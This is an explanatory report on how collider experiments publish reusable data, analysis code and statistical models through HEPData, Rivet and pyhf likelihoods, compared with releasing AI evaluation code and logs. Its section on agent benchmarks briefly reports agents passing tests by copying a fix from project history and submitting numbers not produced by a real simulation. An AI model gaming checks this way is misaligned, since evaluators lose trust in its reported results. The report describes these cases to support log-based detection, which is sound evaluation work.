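# HEPData, Rivet and recasting as a model for releasing AI evaluation code and data

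## What does a collider experiment publish, and why would outsiders reuse it?

Experiments at particle colliders publish data and software as well as journal articles. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), run by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, detectors such as ATLAS and CMS record what comes out when protons collide. The physics collaborations that run these detectors deposit tables of results in a public database, HEPData, and supply many of their analyses as short programs for a public software toolkit, Rivet. For some results they also release the full statistical model. Other physicists use this material to test theories that the original analysis did not test, which they call recasting or reinterpretation. AI evaluations, meaning tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, also produce code, questions and records, and other researchers have begun to reuse them.

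No collaboration can test every theory its data bear on. Physicists have proposed a great many extensions to the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, and each has parameters that can take many values. The LHC experiments have tested only a small subset of the combinations of theory and parameter values they are sensitive to, according to *Reinterpretation of LHC Results for New Physics* (Abdallah, AbdusSalam et al., 2020). Many of the official tests also use "simplified models", which help in looking for a broad type of signal but cannot capture everything a complete theory predicts. *Reinterpretation and preservation of data and analyses in HEP* (Butterworth, Kraml et al., 2025) says the results may also bear on theories that nobody has yet proposed.

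The JADE detector in Hamburg is a precedent for such late reuse. By 2009 it had been shut down for 23 years, but the physicist Siggi Bethke had led an effort to preserve its data and software. With newer theoretical calculations and better simulation, physicists used the old data to measure the strength of the strong nuclear force with a precision that rivalled that of a later, higher-energy collider at CERN. Diaconu and Schwickerath (2025), who describe this work in *Hidden treasures*, expect that a tenth of the LHC's scientific programme will still be unpublished when collisions end, and that nobody will yet have thought of a further tenth. These figures are rough because they are extrapolated from the publication records of older machines.

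### From collision to count

A single search shows what an outsider has to work with. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Search for signatures of electroweakinos*, looked for particles predicted by supersymmetry, an extension of the Standard Model that gives every known particle a partner. In the version tested, collisions produce pairs of heavy particles called neutralinos. Each neutralino decays into a gravitino, which escapes undetected, plus a photon, a Z boson or a Higgs boson. The search therefore required events with an energetic photon, at least one jet (a narrow spray of particles produced by a quark or gluon) and a large amount of apparently missing momentum.

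Bunches of protons cross inside the ATLAS detector 40 million times a second, too often to store the data from every crossing. Custom electronics cut the rate to about 100,000 events a second, and software then cuts it to about 1,250. So ATLAS keeps data from roughly one crossing in 32,000, and no later analysis can recover the rest.

The next step is reconstruction, which turns electrical signals into a list of particles. Software groups neighbouring deposits of energy into clusters. It usually labels a cluster an electron if a charged particle's track leads to it, and a photon if no track does. The protons arrive along the beam line, so the outgoing particles' momenta at right angles to it should add up to nearly zero. Any imbalance, called missing transverse momentum, suggests that something escaped undetected or that the detector made a poor measurement.

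The analysts then defined signal regions, sets of selection criteria under which the new theory would add events. All of them required at least one jet and a photon with transverse momentum above 145 GeV (a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV). The missing momentum also had to point away from the photon and the leading jets, because a mismeasured photon or jet tends to produce false missing momentum along its own direction. The three main regions had different thresholds for the amount of missing momentum and for its significance given the measurement uncertainties.

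Ordinary processes pass these selections too. The most common is a Z boson produced together with a photon, where the Z decays into neutrinos, which also escape unseen. Simulation predicts how often this happens, and ATLAS corrected the predicted rate using control regions, which are selections that resemble the signal regions but contain almost none of the hypothetical signal. For the Z boson, the analysts picked events in which it decayed into two electrons or two muons, left those particles out of the momentum sum so that they were treated as unseen, like neutrinos, and scaled the simulation to match the data. They checked the scaled prediction in separate validation regions before comparing it with the data in the signal regions.

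| Signal region | Missing transverse momentum | Events observed | Background expected | Upper limit on new-physics events (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mass | above 200 GeV | 173 | 214 ± 19 | 20.6 |
| Medium mass | above 300 GeV | 21 | 32.5 ± 3.3 | 7.2 |
| High mass | above 400 GeV | 8 | 14.6 ± 2.0 | 5.4 |

ATLAS found no excess. The counts fell below the prediction by less than two standard deviations, and ATLAS found no fault in the background estimate after further checks. Because of this shortfall, the limits are tighter than expected. In the high-mass region, the expected limit was 10.1 events, about twice the observed limit.

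ATLAS used the counts to exclude neutralinos with masses up to 1.2 TeV (1,200 GeV), depending on how they decay. To somebody with a different theory this is nearly useless, and Abdallah and colleagues say plainly that an exclusion curve drawn for one model does not help reinterpretation. The last column of the table is another matter, since it makes no reference to supersymmetry. Any theory that would have put clearly more than 5.4 extra events into the high-mass region is in trouble. The number a theory predicts is

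$$N = \sigma \times L \times A \times \epsilon$$

where σ is the cross-section, a measure of how readily collisions produce the new particles, and L is the integrated luminosity, a measure of how much collision data the experiment collected (here 140 inverse femtobarns). A, the acceptance, is the fraction of the theory's events that meet the selection criteria before any detector effects, and ε, the efficiency, accounts for what detection and reconstruction do to them. Take an invented theory with a cross-section of 1 femtobarn, an acceptance of 20% and an efficiency of 50%. It predicts 14 events, and the search rules it out, although nobody at ATLAS had it in mind. With a fifth of that cross-section it predicts 2.8 events and survives.

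An outsider can calculate σ from the theory and estimate A from simulated collisions. The efficiency is harder, because it depends on the detector.

### Detector level and particle level

Detectors have gaps, limited resolution and noise, and sometimes miss or misidentify particles. *Measurement of event shape variables using charged particles inside jets* (2026), a CMS paper, lists the consequences for an analysis. An event that should pass the selection may fail it after reconstruction, one that should fail may pass, and an event that belongs in one range of a variable may be counted in the next.

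The doctoral thesis *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) compares two ways physicists deal with detector distortions. They can compare data and theory at detector level, leaving the data uncorrected and passing the theory's simulated events through a simulation of the detector so that both carry the same distortions. Or they can correct the data, which they call unfolding, and report the result at particle level, in terms of the particles before they reached the detector.

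Unfolding starts from a response matrix, which describes how events move between bins (the ranges into which an analysis sorts a variable). *Measurement of dijet angular distributions and search for beyond the standard model* (2026), another CMS paper, uses a relation that in simplified notation reads

$$y_i = \sum_j R_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

where x_j is the true number of events in bin j, R_ij is the fraction of them that the detector places in bin i, b_i is the background, and y_i is the count that the experiment should see. Simulation supplies R, and solving for x gives the particle-level result. Suppose there are two bins and no background. The detector keeps 80% of the first bin's events in place and moves 10% into the second, and it keeps 70% of the second bin's events and moves 10% into the first. It loses the remainder. True counts of 100 and 50 then appear as 85 and 45, and inverting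 the matrix gives back 100 and 50. But if chance lifts the first observed count from 85 to 94, the inversion returns about 111 and 48. The fluctuation has grown, and it has leaked into the other bin with the opposite sign. Anyone who reuses unfolded data therefore needs to know how the errors in different bins are connected.

Experiments usually publish unfolded results for measurements, which determine how often a known process happens, and uncorrected event counts for searches such as the ATLAS one. The division is not strict, and the CMS dijet paper contains both a search and an unfolded measurement. Measurements tend to stay within a "fiducial" region, the range of particle energies and directions that the detector covers well. According to *Robust Independent Validation of Experiment and Theory* (2019), the Rivet version 3 paper, this keeps the unfolding corrections fairly small and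 avoids relying on theory to fill in what the detector could not see. A theorist can then compare simulated particles with the published numbers without simulating the detector.

The correction can introduce assumptions. If analysts subtract a background using the Standard Model's prediction, and the new theory would have changed that background as well, the published number depends partly on the assumption that the new theory is wrong. Abdallah and colleagues recommend defining a measurement only by the particles in the final state, without subtracting other processes that produce the same particles. They also want collaborations to test their procedures on simulated data that contain new physics.

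### Four levels of data

Event counts and unfolded measurements are a small part of a collider experiment's data. DPHEP (Data Preservation in High Energy Physics), an international group, sorts the data into four levels, which Basaglia, Bellis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*. The last column of the table below follows the open data policy that CERN (2020) drew up with the LHC experiments.

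| Level | Contents | Main use | Public at the LHC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Additional information on a published result, such as extra tables and the exact values in a plot | Understanding the result and building on it | Yes, at publication |
| 2 | Events in a simplified format that needs no special software | Teaching and training | Yes, selected subsets |
| 3 | Reconstructed events, with the software to analyse them | Full analyses that accept the existing reconstruction | Yes, after a delay |
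| 4 | Raw data, with the software for reconstruction and simulation | Anything, including a new reconstruction | Small samples at most |

For level 3 data, the experiments aim to begin releases within five years of the end of a data-taking period. They may hold back data that their own members are still analysing, and they promise the full datasets only when the collaboration closes. CERN says it keeps level 4 data back because the volume is enormous, processing it takes extensive computing, and interpreting it requires detailed knowledge of the detector. Even members of the collaborations have no general direct access to the raw data, and central teams reconstruct it for everyone.

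A collaboration can preserve data without publishing them. According to Diaconu and Schwickerath, most collaborations now aim to preserve everything up to level 4 for their own future use, while CERN's Open Data portal concentrates on levels 2 and 3. Recasting draws mostly on level 1, the smallest and cheapest of the four. Experiments supply it unevenly, and Butterworth and colleagues complain that only a fraction of LHC publications come with reusable material on HEPData.

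### The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. Each question or task is an item, and a fixed collection of items with their solutions is a benchmark. In the simplest case, an item is a multiple-choice question and the model answers with a single letter. Many current evaluations instead test agents, which are systems that take a series of actions, such as running code or searching the web. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's language model from its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and feedback loops that let the model act. A harness hosts the agent's working environment, tracks what the model does and handles the grading. The grader may be an exact-match rule, a set of software tests or another language model.

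A convenient example is the benchmark that Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIDER-BENCH*, built, because its items are themselves pieces of collider physics. Each of the ten items names a published CMS search and a theory that CMS tested in it, and asks the agent to predict how many events that theory adds to each bin of a signal region. The agent receives the paper, public simulation software and two and a half hours. The scaffolds are commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. (Faroughy and colleagues call these tools harnesses, and usage in the field does vary.) Every agent attempts every item three times, since the same agent can do well on one run and badly on the next. The grader compares the agent's predicted counts ŷ with reference counts y* that the agent cannot see:

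$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (\hat{y}_k - y^*_k)^2}{\sum_k (y^*_k)^2}}$$

If the reference counts are 10, 5 and 1 and the agent submits 8, 6 and 1, then d is about 0.20. An attempt succeeds if d is below 0.33, which was the largest error on any item when a physicist supervised the AI. The success rate over the ten items is the headline score that readers use to compare models.

The log behind that number is the full record of a run, with the instructions, the model's outputs, every tool call and its result, and the grading. A score alone may mislead. In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, an agent that repairs a software bug may have understood the fault or may have copied the fix from the project's history, and it passes either way. For this reason, Faroughy and colleagues have a second language model read each run's log and flag submissions whose numbers did not come from a real simulation.

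### Reanalysis, rerun and recasting

Outsiders can reuse such material in several ways, which require very different things. Reanalysis means drawing new conclusions from results already recorded. Kirgis and colleagues did this when they read hundreds of public agent logs and classified the ways scores had overstated or understated what the agents could do. They did not have to run an agent, but they needed the logs because they could have learned almost nothing from a table of final scores.

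Rerunning a benchmark requires working code and a model to test. Faroughy and colleagues have released their tasks, their harness and a software container that reproduces the environment, so anyone with access to a newer model can test it on the same ten items. This produces a new measurement of a system that may not have existed when the benchmark came out.

Recasting tests a new hypothesis against existing data. *Constraining new physics with collider measurements of Standard Model signatures* (2016) is an early example that uses measurements instead of searches. The collaborations had published these measurements as studies of known processes. The paper examines whether a proposed new particle would have noticeably changed the measured distributions. If so, the existing data already count against the particle. The choice of data depended mainly on which particle-level measurements already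 had a Rivet program. The paper leaves out one type of event that could in principle have provided powerful constraints, because no fully corrected particle-level data were available for it.

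## How do HEPData and Rivet work?

An outsider who wants to test a theory against a published measurement needs the measured numbers in a form software can read and an exact definition of the quantity measured. HEPData stores the numbers, and Rivet turns the definition into a program that computes the same quantity from simulated collisions.

### From hand-copied tables to uploads

Durham University in England has maintained HEPData since the mid-1970s, and Mike Whalley managed it for 34 years. For decades, the staff copied published results into the database themselves. In 2006, according to *HepData and JetWeb*, they still typically collected results by hand, although a few experiments made sure that their own data was included. HEPData's current manager, Watt (2024), says the staff have since phased out this work and the experiments now prepare and upload their own tables.

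*HEPData* (Maguire, Heinrich and Watt, 2017) describes the complete rewrite in 2015 and 2016 that produced the present site. The old site kept everything in a relational database. The new one keeps the data points in text files and indexes only the descriptions, because physicists search for a type of collision or a measured quantity, not an individual value. The developers considered ROOT, the file format of the field's standard analysis software, as a universal input format, but rejected it because it could not represent all the kinds of data already in the collection, particularly the descriptions of the tables.

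CERN hosts HEPData, Durham runs it, and the Science and Technology Facilities Council, a British public funder, pays for it. In November 2024 it had two staff, one for management and user support and one for software, and held about 138,000 tables from more than 10,000 publications. By February 2025 it covered nearly 10,500 publications, according to its software developer (Byers, 2025). Experiments add around 300 submissions a year. All the data files took up 120 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. CERN's Open Data portal, which holds collision events, has more than 6 petabytes, about 50,000 times as much.

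### One record

HEPData's record for an ATLAS measurement of high-momentum top quarks begins with a table of contents. The next two tables give particle-level cross-sections, first the total and then the values in bins of the top quark's transverse momentum. ATLAS also supplied a separate table with the covariance matrix for those bins, which describes how their errors are correlated.

Each table is a text file with two parts, one for the independent variables (usually the bins) and one for the dependent variables (the results). Here is a shortened example with invented numbers:

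```yaml
independent_variables:
- header: {name: Transverse momentum, units: GeV}
  values:
  - {low: 200, high: 300}
  - {low: 300, high: 400}
dependent_variables:
- header: {name: Cross-section, units: fb}
  values:
  - value: 100
    errors:
    - {symerror: 3, label: stat}
    - {symerror: 4, label: jet energy}
  - value: 60
    errors:
    - {symerror: 3, label: stat}
    - {symerror: 4, label: jet energy}
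```

The separate errors matter as soon as somebody compares the table with a theory. In the simplest case the statistical errors in the two bins are independent. A mistake in the calibration of jet energies is different, because it would push both bins up or both down. The covariance matrix combines the two kinds of error:

$$C_{ij} = s_i^2\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_k e_{ik}\,e_{jk}$$

Here s_i is the statistical error in bin i, e_ik is the shift that error source k causes in bin i, and δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same bin and 0 otherwise. In the example each bin has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25, and the covariance between the bins is 4 × 4 = 16. A common measure of the disagreement between the data d and a theory's prediction t is

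$$\chi^2 = \sum_{ij}(d_i - t_i)\,(C^{-1})_{ij}\,(d_j - t_j)$$

A theory that overshoots both bins by 5 has a χ² of 1.2, because one calibration error could account for most of both discrepancies. A theory that overshoots one bin by 5 and undershoots the other by 5 has a χ² of 5.6. Someone who knew only the total error of ±5 on each bin would calculate a χ² of 2 in both cases.

The record and each of its tables have a DOI, a permanent identifier like those journals give to articles. The DOI of the top-quark record ends in "134011.v2", where "v2" means the second version, and its third table adds "/t3". When an experiment corrects a mistake, HEPData keeps the old version and gives the new one its own DOI, so that later authors can cite exactly the numbers they used. Maguire and colleagues expected that INSPIRE, the field's literature database, would eventually track citations of these DOIs,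 but in late 2024 Watt still listed this among future plans. HEPData also converts tables on request into other formats, including CSV for spreadsheets and YODA, the format Rivet uses.

Three people work on a record before it goes public. A coordinator, typically someone fairly senior in the experiment, opens the submission. An uploader, perhaps the doctoral student who did the analysis, prepares the files, and software checks that they follow the format. A reviewer, perhaps the student's supervisor, then marks each table as passed or as needing attention, using a plot that the site draws beside it. The coordinator can publish the record only when every table has passed. All three people normally come from the experiment, so this is an internal check, not outside refereeing.

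Some HEPData tables are incomplete or wrong. For *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, Sahin and Özcan (2026) needed the observed limits, the expected limits and their uncertainty bands from 55 ATLAS and CMS publications. HEPData listed entries for 59% of the plots they used. They compared the tables with the published curves for nine of the publications, which contained 94 plots. A complete table matched the plot in 77 cases, and 1,522 of the 1,523 points they could compare agreed. For nine other plots, no table reproduced the observed limit. Three tables lacked one of the two bands, and five contained inconsistent numbers that a format check cannot catch, such as a two-standard-deviation band no wider than the one-standard-deviation band. Of the 117 CMS plots available on HEPData, 46 had different labels there than in the publication. Sahin and Özcan took their data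 from the vector graphics of the published figures instead.

### Attachments

HEPData draws its tables in the browser, so they have to be about a megabyte or less. Experiments can attach larger or non-tabular files to a record in any format, and Basaglia and colleagues recommend a general repository such as Zenodo for data that do not suit HEPData. Attachments are easy to supply but much harder to reuse, because HEPData cannot plot or convert them and the usual format check does not apply. For example, one search might attach its detection efficiencies as a spreadsheet in percent and another as a picture of a graph. A person can use either, but a program that has to read a hundred searches needs special code for each layout, and somebody has to find out what every column means.

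Such files were also hard to find. HEPData made their descriptions searchable only in May 2024. It used to recognise attached statistical models, which some experiments publish with their searches, by looking for words such as "likelihoods" in the description. This method was ambiguous, according to the HEPData documentation page *Analyses*. In October 2025 HEPData phased it out in favour of a field where the uploader declares the file type. HEPData still does not check that the contents of these model files have the right format.

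### What a Rivet routine does

Rivet first came out in 2010. The idea goes back to HZTool, a Fortran package that two experiments at the HERA collider in Hamburg wrote to compare their measurements with simulations and with each other. Rivet gets its simulated collisions from an event generator, a program that takes a theory and produces random collisions with the frequencies the theory predicts. Different generators can all write their events in a common format, HepMC, which lists the particles in each event with standard codes for their types. The same analysis routine therefore works with any generator.

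A routine has three stages, called *init*, *analyze* and *finalize*. The pseudocode below is for an imaginary measurement of jets with missing transverse momentum. The thresholds are invented, but the measurement is loosely modelled on the ATLAS Collaboration's *Differential cross-sections for events with missing transverse momentum and jets* (2024), an unfolded measurement that ATLAS designed for comparison with theories.

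```
init:
    visible = stable particles that a detector could see
    jets    = visible particles grouped into jets
    missing = size of the visible particles' total transverse momentum
    hist    = empty histogram with the bins of HEPData table d01-x01-y01

analyze, for each event:
    if there is an electron or muon above 10 GeV:  reject
    if there is no jet above 120 GeV:              reject
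    if missing is below 200 GeV:                   reject
    add the event's weight to the bin of hist that contains missing

finalize:
    multiply hist by (cross-section / sum of the weights of all events)
```

Rivet provides ready-made components, called projections, for calculations such as finding jets or adding up momenta, so people writing routines don't have to code these themselves. If fifty routines need the same jets, Rivet computes them once per event and reuses the result, which makes it practical to run hundreds of routines together.

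Rivet's definitions rely as far as possible on the particles that emerge at the end of a collision. A generator's file may also contain intermediate steps, such as the quarks from which a jet grew, but these depend on how the generator works, and no experiment observes them. Published measurements have not always followed this principle. Older versions of Rivet had a projection for W bosons, which often decay into a charged particle and an unseen neutrino. The projection had to guess the missing information, and the method of guessing varied between analyses. The developers removed it in version 4. *Robust Independent Validation of Experiment and Theory*, the release note for that version, says that rewriting the affected routines clarified theoretical assumptions that had been obscure in the measurements themselves.

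The label "d01-x01-y01" connects the routine to the data. HEPData builds it from the table's number in the record (d01) and the position of the result within the table (y01), while x01 never changes. Rivet takes the bin edges from that table, so the prediction and the measurement have the same bins. A table's number can differ from its name, as in the top-quark record, where "Table 2" is the third table because a table of contents comes first. If a routine and a record number their tables differently, the uploader can write the routine's label into the HEPData table.

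To write a routine, authors first run a script that uses the paper's INSPIRE number to fetch the HEPData tables and produce a template. If they want the routine in the official collection, they also supply a description, plot settings and evidence that they have validated it. The Rivet team then keeps the code working as Rivet changes.

### A new theory from start to finish

In an invented theory, collisions produce invisible particles along with jets, with a cross-section of 50 femtobarns. A physicist generates 100,000 events, each with a weight of 1, and runs the routine on them. If 6,000 events pass the selections and fall into the highest bin, in the last stage Rivet converts this count into a predicted cross-section of 50 × 6,000 / 100,000 = 3 femtobarns for that bin.

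The ratio 6,000 / 100,000 is the acceptance. The calculation does not include the efficiency, because unfolding has already corrected the data for it. It does not include the amount of collision data either, because the experiment reports a cross-section rather than a count.

Suppose also that the experiment measured 10 ± 1 femtobarns in this bin and that the Standard Model predicts 10.2 ± 0.5, which gives a χ² of 0.03. Adding the new theory raises the prediction to 13.2 and χ² to 8.2, so the measurement excludes the theory with more than 95% confidence.

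Contur, a toolkit built on Rivet, does this for a large part of the LHC's measurements at once. *Constraints On New Theories Using Rivet* (Buckley, Butterworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Contur's library contains more than 1,000 measurements from 150 publications, most of them by ATLAS and CMS. The user supplies simulated events for everything the theory predicts. Contur runs them through Rivet, adds the resulting histograms to the Standard Model prediction and calculates whether this improves or worsens the agreement with the data, using covariance matrices where the experiments have published them. Repeating this for many values of the theory's parameters gives a map of the excluded combinations. Contur can also handle theories that lower the rate of a known process through quantum interference, if the generator produces events with negative weights.

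Until fairly recently, Contur's main method was to add the new signal directly to the measured data, which assumes that the data contain only Standard Model physics. This can rule out a theory but cannot find evidence for it. Version 3 compares the data with a Standard Model prediction by default, and it can also fit a multiplier for the signal. If the largest allowed multiplier is 0.5, the new particles can appear at no more than half the rate the theory predicts. A positive best-fit multiplier that clearly improves the agreement with the data would be a hint in the theory's favour.

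Corpe, Goudelis and colleagues (2024) extended the method to theories that propose long-lived particles, which travel a noticeable distance before they decay. The measurements in Rivet concern particles that come straight from the collision. But decay times are random, so some long-lived particles decay early enough that their products appear to come straight from the collision too. Others affect the measurements because the rest of the event recoils against them. Corpe and colleagues adapted Contur to count both effects and set new limits on several popular models, using dozens of ATLAS and CMS measurements of Standard Model processes.

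Physicists use the routines to test new theories, and developers of event generators use them to adjust, or "tune", the parts of a simulation that cannot be calculated from first principles. Much of this tuning relies on data from LEP, the electron–positron collider that CERN closed in 2000 to make way for the LHC. Most of the LEP routines were written many years after the original analyses, according to DPHEP's 2026 report. The report warns against relying on routines being written that late for the LHC, where analyses are more complex and harder to reconstruct. Contur can use a measurement only if someone has written a routine for it, and *AgentRivet* (Pilkington, 2026) reports that 39% of measurements have a public, documented one.

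### Version 4 and the shared schema

Rivet 4.0.0 was released in February 2024. The collection then contained more than 1,500 analyses, up from about 900 in the version 3 paper. The new version changed the programming interface, so older routines no longer worked as written. The team converted the routines in the official collection, but people with private routines had to convert their own. In the release announcement, the team pointed out that this was one more reason to submit them.

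Many of the other changes let Rivet handle data that did not fit the old design. Rivet used to store whole-number quantities, such as the number of particles in an event, in bins with made-up widths, but version 4 can store them as whole numbers. It can also load a trained neural network from a file in the open ONNX format. Experiments increasingly use neural networks to select events, and no written list of thresholds can reproduce such a selection. According to the release note, the software that runs the networks keeps changing, and nobody yet knows how long the files will stay usable.

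Version 4.1.3, released in May 2026, added 20 routines for measurements from the LHC and from the Belle and BESIII experiments in Asia. It also restored a normalisation that the previous release had accidentally switched off in one run mode. A fault in a shared tool can affect every analysis that uses it, so anyone who publishes a result from Rivet should give the version number.

The same release adopted a shared schema for linking code to data. Rivet already published a list that paired each paper's INSPIRE number with the names of its Rivet routines, and HEPData read the list every night and added links to its records. As more tools joined, a common layout became useful, and one is described on the *Results* page of OpenMAPP, a project that connects HEPData with analysis tools. Each tool publishes a file with its name and version, a pattern for building links, and an entry for every paper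 it covers. A physicist who opens a HEPData record then sees which tools have code for that analysis. Seven tools supply this information, including Rivet and several that specialise in recasting searches.

### Why searches fit less well

Rivet's developers call unfolded measurements the "gold standard" for publishing collider results, but experiments rarely unfold a search. *Robust Independent Validation of Experiment and Theory*, the paper on Rivet version 3, gives several reasons. Unfolding needs a response matrix, which analysts estimate from large numbers of simulated events. Searches often look at extreme energies, where simulating enough events may take too much computing. Real events are also scarce at these energies. The high-mass region of the ATLAS photon search contained eight, and unfolding so few can magnify chance fluctuations enough to make the result useless. Experiments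 also compete with each other, and unfolding takes time without helping to exclude more of the simplified models on which searches usually report.

A Rivet routine for a search therefore has to distort the simulated particles before it applies the selections. Rivet has had tools for this since 2016. If a detector finds 80% of electrons at a certain momentum, the routine randomly discards one in five simulated electrons at that momentum. It then shifts the remaining electrons' momenta by random amounts that match the detector's resolution. Each routine can have its own settings, which is useful because detectors and reconstruction software change.

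This is a rough substitute for the experiment's own simulation, which follows particles through the detector material and then runs the private reconstruction software. Whoever writes a routine needs a cut-flow to check whether the substitute is good enough. A cut-flow lists how many events from a known signal survive each selection in turn. The writer runs the same signal through the routine and compares the numbers at every step. For many searches, the cut-flow is the only published check this detailed. Without it, a writer whose final count disagrees with the experiment's has little chance of finding out which selection went wrong.

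## What does a published likelihood add?

To test a theory against a search, an outsider estimates how many events the theory adds to each signal region. To judge whether the data rule the theory out, the outsider also needs to know how much of the background error the regions share, as with the two HEPData bins that shared a jet calibration. A table of counts gives only each region's total error, while a published statistical model also includes the shared part.

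### Two regions with one calibration

A hypothetical search has two regions, A and B. In each, the expected background is 400 events and the observed count is 400. The background estimate in each region has an uncertainty of 40 events, which comes entirely from one calibration shared by both. A theory predicts 60 additional events in A and none in B.

An outsider who uses only A has to allow for chance, which gives the count a variance of 400, and for uncertainty in the calibration, which adds 40² = 1,600. The data therefore disfavour the theory at only 60/√2000 = 1.3 standard deviations. The theory can still fit the data if the calibration has made the background estimate about 48 events too high.

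B contains no signal, so its count measures the background. If the estimate for A were 48 events too high, the estimate for B would also be 48 too high, and the experiment should have seen about 352 events there instead of 400. Combining B's count with the original calibration reduces the variance of the background estimate from 1,600 to 1/(1/1600 + 1/400) = 320. The data now disfavour the theory at 60/√(400 + 320) = 2.2 standard deviations.

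Ignoring the correlation can also overstate the evidence. If the theory added 60 events to both regions, someone who treated the two errors as independent would get 1.9 standard deviations instead of 1.4.

### The HistFactory formula

Most ATLAS searches use a family of statistical models called HistFactory, for analyses that count events in bins. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Reproducing searches for new physics with the ATLAS experiment* (2019) sets out the formula, which in slightly changed notation is

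$$f(n, a \mid \eta, \chi) = \prod_{c}\prod_{b} \mathrm{Pois}\big(n_{cb} \mid \nu_{cb}(\eta, \chi)\big)\;\prod_{k} C_k(a_k \mid \chi_k)$$

Here f is the probability of the data n and a given the parameters η and χ. The index c runs over the channels, which are the signal and control regions, and b runs over the bins in each channel. n_cb is the number of events observed in bin b of channel c, and ν_cb is the number the model predicts. Pois(n | ν) = νⁿe^(−ν)/n! is the probability of counting n events when the expected number is ν.

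The free parameters η can take whatever values fit the counts best. One of them is usually the signal strength μ, which multiplies the number of events the new theory predicts, so that μ = 0 means no signal and μ = 1 means the full prediction. The constrained parameters χ describe quantities for which there is separate information, such as a calibration. For χ_k, that information is an auxiliary measurement with the result a_k, and the constraint term C_k is the probability of that result if the true value is χ_k. C_k is often a Gaussian, and it penalises a fit for moving the calibration far from its measured value. All the parameters except those of interest, here μ, are nuisance parameters.

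The expected count in a bin is a sum over the physical processes that contribute to it:

$$\nu_{cb} = \sum_s \Big(\prod_{\kappa} \kappa_{scb}\Big)\Big(\nu^0_{scb} + \sum_{\Delta} \Delta_{scb}\Big)$$

The index s labels the process, and ν⁰ is its nominal number of events. The parameters determine the factors κ, which multiply this number, and the shifts Δ, which add to it. For example, an uncertainty in the amount of collision data enters as a factor κ that is the same in every bin, while an uncertainty in the jet calibration may enter as a shift Δ that moves events from one bin to another.

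For regions A and B, with the observed counts entered, the model becomes the likelihood

$$L(\mu, \alpha) = \mathrm{Pois}(400 \mid 60\mu + 400 + 40\alpha)\;\mathrm{Pois}(400 \mid 400 + 40\alpha)\;\frac{e^{-\alpha^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where α is the calibration error in units of its standard deviation. The same α appears in both Poisson terms, and this is how the formula expresses a shared error. If μ is 0, then α = 0 fits both counts perfectly. If μ is 1, the best compromise is an α of about −0.6, which gives an expected 435 events in A (too many) and 375 in B (too few). Choosing the best nuisance parameters for each value of μ in this way is called profiling.

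Real models are much larger. The first one ATLAS released came from a search for bottom squarks, the supersymmetric partners of bottom quarks. The model for one of the search's three sets of regions has two channels of three bins each, eight background processes and more than fifty parameters, many of them for the efficiencies and energy scales of electrons, muons and jets.

### Replacing the signal

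HistFactory models used to consist of XML files together with histograms in the ROOT format, so anyone who wanted to use them needed ROOT. In 2019 ATLAS began to publish them as JSON, a plain-text format that nearly every programming language can read. The program pyhf, which Feickert, Heinrich and Stark (2022), in *pyhf*, describe as the first implementation of HistFactory in pure Python, reads these files and does the fits. A file for the two invented regions could look like this:

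```json
{
  "channels": [
    {"name": "A", "samples": [
      {"name": "signal", "data": [25],
       "modifiers": [{"name": "mu", "type": "normfactor", "data": null}]},
      {"name": "background", "data": [400],
       "modifiers": [{"name": "calibration", "type": "histosys",
                      "data": {"hi_data": [440], "lo_data": [360]}}]}]},
    {"name": "B", "samples": [
      {"name": "background", "data": [400],
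       "modifiers": [{"name": "calibration", "type": "histosys",
                      "data": {"hi_data": [440], "lo_data": [360]}}]}]}
  ],
  "observations": [{"name": "A", "data": [400]},
                   {"name": "B", "data": [400]}],
  "measurements": [{"name": "fit",
                    "config": {"poi": "mu", "parameters": []}}],
  "version": "1.0.0"
}
```

The name "calibration" occurs in both regions, and modifiers with the same name share a parameter. The 25 signal events belong to the theory that the experiment tested. To test another theory, an outsider writes a patch, a short list of changes to the file, and leaves the rest alone:

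```python
import json, jsonpatch, pyhf

published = json.load(open("published.json"))
patch = jsonpatch.JsonPatch([
    {"op": "replace",
     "path": "/channels/0/samples/0/data",
     "value": [60]}
])
workspace = pyhf.Workspace(patch.apply(published))
model = workspace.model()
data = workspace.data(model)
print(pyhf.infer.hypotest(1.0, data, model))
```

The path leads to the first sample of the first channel (indices start at zero), and the last line tests the theory at μ = 1. The result, called CLs, is the probability of data at least this unfavourable to the theory if the theory is right, divided by the same probability if there is only background. The division protects against excluding a theory to which the search is hardly sensitive. By convention, physicists exclude a theory at 95% confidence if CLs is below 0.05. In the example it is about 0.03. If the outsider deletes region B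 from the file, CLs rises to about 0.18 and the theory is no longer excluded.

For its real searches, ATLAS typically supplies a file with only the backgrounds and a collection of patches, one for each set of particle masses it tested. An outsider starts from the background file and adds a new signal. Some recasting programs do this automatically, although the details can be fiddly. CheckMATE, for example, needs an extra file that translates its names for the signal regions into those of ATLAS (Lara and Rolbiecki, 2025, *Implementation of full and simplified likelihoods in CheckMATE*). The outsider still has to estimate the 60 events, including the effects of the detector, because the model doesn't include a way to calculate them.

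ATLAS repeated the bottom-squark fits with ROOT and with pyhf to check that nothing important was lost in the translation to JSON. In one signal region the expected background was 8.35 events with ROOT and 8.37 with pyhf, and the curves that separate excluded from allowed masses coincided.

### Bare limits, simplified likelihoods and full models

When a search publishes only counts and total errors, outsiders usually fall back on testing a theory only in the region where the search should be most sensitive to it. They must choose that region from the expected counts, without looking at the data, because picking the region where a fluctuation most favours exclusion would exclude too many theories.

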